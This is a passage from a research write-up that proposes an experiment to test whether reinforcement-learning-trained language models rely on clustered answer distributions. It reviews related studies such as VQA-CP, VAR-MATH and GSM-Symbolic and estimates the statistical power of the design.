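### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trained a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with clustered answers and then changed only the answers, though each did part of this. VQA-CP changed which answers were common between training and testing, but its models learned from labelled examples. Charton compared natural and evenly spread answer distributions, but also used labelled examples. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on fresh arithmetic problems, but did not train on clustered answers and test on different ones. VAR-MATH compares models before and after reinforcement learning, but its new versions of the problems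 differ in arithmetic and familiarity as well as in their answers.

GSM-Symbolic's templates could supply much of the material for a direct test. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 10,000 training problems from 50 templates for a more difficult version of the benchmark, and used them to fine-tune a small model, Phi-3.5. Researchers could generate the clustered and evenly spread training sets in a similar way, though some templates would need wider number ranges.

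The number of templates would limit how small an effect the experiment could detect. With 100 templates and many problems from each, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop if the standard deviation of the true drop across templates were about 18 points. If the drop varied more, the experiment would need more templates.
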